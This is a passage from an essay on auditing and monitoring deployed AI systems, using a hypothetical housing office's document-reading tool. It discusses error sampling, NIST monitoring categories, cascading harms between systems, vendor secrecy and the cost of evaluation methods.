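| Comparison | The office calculates the share of errors corrected in each group | Fairness assessment | The procedure may help some applicants much more than others |

The harm analysis adds a document, but it also changes the solution. The office might have written a clearer refusal letter if it had relied on the interviews alone. An applicant could then have proved the mistake and still lost the flat, so the notice has to come before the refusal. A seven-day wait delays the decision for other families, and the office should record that delay in MAP.

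The final comparison needs figures from two sources. Suppose the office sends 1,000 notices and the tool's error rates are still 30 per cent for applications with foreign documents and 5 per cent for the rest.

| | Foreign documents | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 80 | 920 |
| Seriously wrong scores | 24 | 46 |
| Errors corrected by applicants | 6 | 37 |
| Corrections per notice | 7.5% | 4.0% |
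| Share of errors corrected | 25% | 80% |

The error rates from testing show that people with foreign documents correct only a quarter of the errors that affect them, perhaps because the notices are in a language they don't read well. The log contains only the notices and corrections. In it, these people correct their files almost twice as often as others, so the procedure seems to work especially well for them, and without the tests the office would have had no reason to translate the notices.

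If the office also recorded which uncorrected errors led to someone losing a flat, it would have evidence linking a fault in one component to a harm a person experienced. Rismani and colleagues could not find evidence of this kind.

### Change after deployment

A vendor can update the document reader the week after the housing office finishes this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories, and the office could watch for a sign in each. The NIST report draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

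| Category | What it checks | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The reader makes more mistakes after an update |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available | Uploads fail in the evenings |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results from it | Officers open fewer files each month |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | The reader accepts forged payslips |
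| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusals go out without the promised review |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes "human flourishing" | Some groups gradually stop applying |

The categories help an office notice what it isn't monitoring, but they include no procedure or limit for any of these signs. Workshop participants complained that it is often unclear what to monitor, and the report leaves open how often to monitor. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, invites comments on how best to support monitoring.

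The six methods can supply some of the missing detail. A hazard analysis identifies dangerous conditions, and a requirement can set the point at which somebody must act. But few of the measures in the research literature were designed for this. Of the papers Rismani and colleagues reviewed, only a few on energy and emissions discussed using a measure for long-term monitoring.

A common difficulty is the lack of correct answers to compare with the system's output. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that calls such answers "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". In the housing office, somebody has to reread an applicant's documents to find out whether a score was wrong, so the office can check only a sample.

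A small sample from the affected group can reveal a change more clearly than a larger random sample. Suppose an update raises the error rate for files with foreign documents from 30 to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, so that the overall rate rises from 7 to 8.6 per cent. In a random sample of 100 files, a reviewer would expect eight or nine errors instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In 50 files with foreign documents, which would take half the time to review, the reviewer would expect 25 errors instead of 15, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

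The office could design that second check only because an audit had already found the weakness. Workshop participants warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. If the next update makes payslip reading less accurate instead, the office will miss the problem unless it also keeps a random sample.

Complaints cannot fully replace sampling. Participants expected most people to ignore automatic surveys and most of those who replied to be unhappy. People may also not know they can report a problem. Logs have gaps too, because the vendor and the office hold different parts of them, and staff may use other AI tools through personal accounts.

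*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating audits as continuous statistical monitoring. Auditors would estimate the risk that a system is violating a set limit, allowing for noisy or missing data. This suits the housing office's samples, but people must first agree on the limit. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica found a racial disparity in false positive rates, and the developer replied that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. More frequent monitoring would have given both sides more data without settling which measure should count.

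### Effects that cascade between systems

By the time an office corrects its own file, another office may have copied the mistake. Suppose the housing tool passes the misread date of birth to the city's benefits system, which rejects the applicant's claim because the date doesn't match. Without proof of benefits, the applicant gets a lower housing score the next year. The housing office's log shows a successful correction, and the benefits office's log shows a correct response to mismatched data.

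Neumann and Singh (2026) call this kind of build-up a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's remark ends up in a formal report.

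An auditor who tests only the language model would see a reasonable reply to a person in crisis, while one who tests the whole chatbot might notice the unwarranted report but would not necessarily learn which component caused it. Each company in the chain typically sees and controls only its own part. AI agents make the chain harder to audit because they can choose other services while they work, so it may change after an auditor examines it.

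Neumann and Singh's paper argues for a new kind of audit using a hypothetical example, so it does not show how common such harms are. Davis and colleagues' review supports the claim that auditors neglect them. Only 29.3 per cent of the documents it reviewed covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, even though many companies build products on the same few models. In those that did, the companies that supply the models and the companies that use them rarely worked together to trace a risk through the whole chain.

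Dependence on a supplier can also cause trouble when the model works well. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. A housing office whose document reader relied on another company's model could also lose access without warning, so its hazard analysis should include a day when the document reader is unavailable.

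In principle, a harm analysis can include several organisations. The housing and benefits offices could draw one control diagram together and add a requirement that each sends its corrections to the other. But this needs staff from both offices, and perhaps neither manager has the authority or budget to start it. The housing office can at least list every system that receives its data, so that applicants know where else to look for the mistake.

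### Slow social and political harms

Some harms develop over years even though no single decision looks wrong. Suppose most of the city's large flats are on two estates. The office correctly offers these flats to large families, many of whom are recent migrants. After ten years, the city is more segregated, and the schools near the two estates are overcrowded. An audit would find accurate scores, and every applicant might have been content with the offer.

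Existing measures hardly cover cultural, socio-economic or political harm. In the review by Rismani and colleagues, 205 of the 791 measures address social system harms, but all of these concern either environmental damage or loss of information, such as explanations that users cannot follow. Rao and colleagues found a similar problem with incident reports, which may miss a harm that is spread over thousands of people and that no individual can observe.

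Designers can use a value scenario set ten years ahead to imagine such changes, and a mapping team can record the risk of segregation. The office could then compare the city's districts each year. Finding the cause would be much harder, because rents, migration and school policy change at the same time. A comparison with similar cities that allocate flats differently would help, but a university or a national statistics office would need to do it. The tool may no longer be in use by the time the results are clear.

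People also disagree about what counts as a political harm. A council that uses software to rank people may work faster but become less answerable to voters. Some residents would welcome this trade-off and others would object. More data on waiting times could inform the debate, but elected councillors should decide whether to use the software at all.

### Secrecy, cost and incentives

Vendor secrecy limits some methods more than others. Without the vendor's help, an auditor can find that foreign documents lower scores but may not learn why. A traceability matrix may lack the model's version number, and a harm analyst may have to guess how the tool responds to a blurred scan. Interviews with applicants and counts of offers depend much less on the vendor. An office can therefore learn a lot about its own decisions even if the vendor won't cooperate, though it may be unable to fix the tool.

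Secrecy affects published audits too. Only about a quarter of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed discuss outside vendors' involvement, and nearly 75 per cent use an internal approach. Internal audits may overlook some problems because, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. Davis and colleagues point out that regulators in a joint inspection programme for medical devices get full access to the systems they audit. Trade secrets therefore need not rule out inspection, but a single housing office has far less power to demand it than a group of national regulators.

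Secrecy can also protect applicants. An activity log may contain details of their health or income, which the office often cannot lawfully share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because a date and a few details can identify someone. The office could let an auditor work with the records on its premises, or run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists.

Cost limits even the methods that don't need a vendor. Interviews require interpreters, audits require specialists, and someone has to keep the matrix up to date. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to hire qualified people and may avoid monitoring because of its cost. A small office pays almost as much as a large one to set up a review, but spreads the cost over fewer applicants.

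Incentives may be the most serious constraint, because a manager can choose which facts the office collects. If the office never records where documents come from, it can't calculate an embarrassing error rate for foreign ones. A manager who wants praise from applicants can interview only those who received flats. Vendors have similar reasons to avoid finding problems, and Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition rewards AI companies for releasing models quickly instead of evaluating them carefully.

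Several of these constraints coincided in a tool that a public agency was testing for allocating housing assistance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a structured outside review on the tool and interviewed seven people who had commissioned, built or used it. One user wanted to know how the tool affected the people it was meant to help but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, so some knowledge of early decisions had been lost.

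The reviewers did not collect data on the system's results or interview anyone in need of housing. One staff member thought these people might not understand the questions. Kim and colleagues also asked six experts about the review, and one could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it voluntarily. A legal requirement could overcome that reluctance, but New York's hiring law shows that a weakly enforced requirement may achieve little.

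### The case against adding methods

Using more methods can add paperwork without making anyone safer. Kim and colleagues warn of "performative compliance", in which an organisation carries out an evaluation mainly to be seen doing so. They cite a finding that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools come with no evidence that they are usable or effective. According to a review cited by De Miguel Velazquez, researchers who test such tools often ask whether people find them easy to use rather than whether they achieve their purpose.

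Paperwork also takes time from other work. Suppose the housing office spends 1,250 staff hours on the six methods and changes nothing. At 15 minutes a file, its officers could have used that time to read all 5,000 applications that arrive on busy days, about 350 of which have seriously wrong scores. If the officers had corrected four in five of those scores, 280 more decisions would have been based on sound scores, so the paperwork would have left those applicants worse off.

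Long procedures can also delay useful research. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that field studies can wait months for approval even when they are exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. The vendor may replace the model during that wait.

The objection is stronger against an office that already knows what is wrong and writes another report instead of fixing it than against one that doesn't know. The housing office's managers would have had no reason to spend extra hours on busy days until they saw the problem in a control diagram, which was perhaps an afternoon's work. Early checks can also save money. Kim and colleagues describe a document-tagging tool at a private firm, where one designer admitted to "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool, and a few conversations with its intended users at the start might have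 saved the cost of building it.

A lack of evidence that a method works is also different from evidence that it fails. Kim and colleagues describe a multi-year randomised study that could test whether their review improves AI systems, but consider it beyond the scope of their work. Until someone runs such a study, an office can check each year which documents changed a decision and stop producing the rest. It should make an exception for documents meant for rare emergencies, such as a plan for when the tool fails, which may be worth keeping even if nobody reads them for years.
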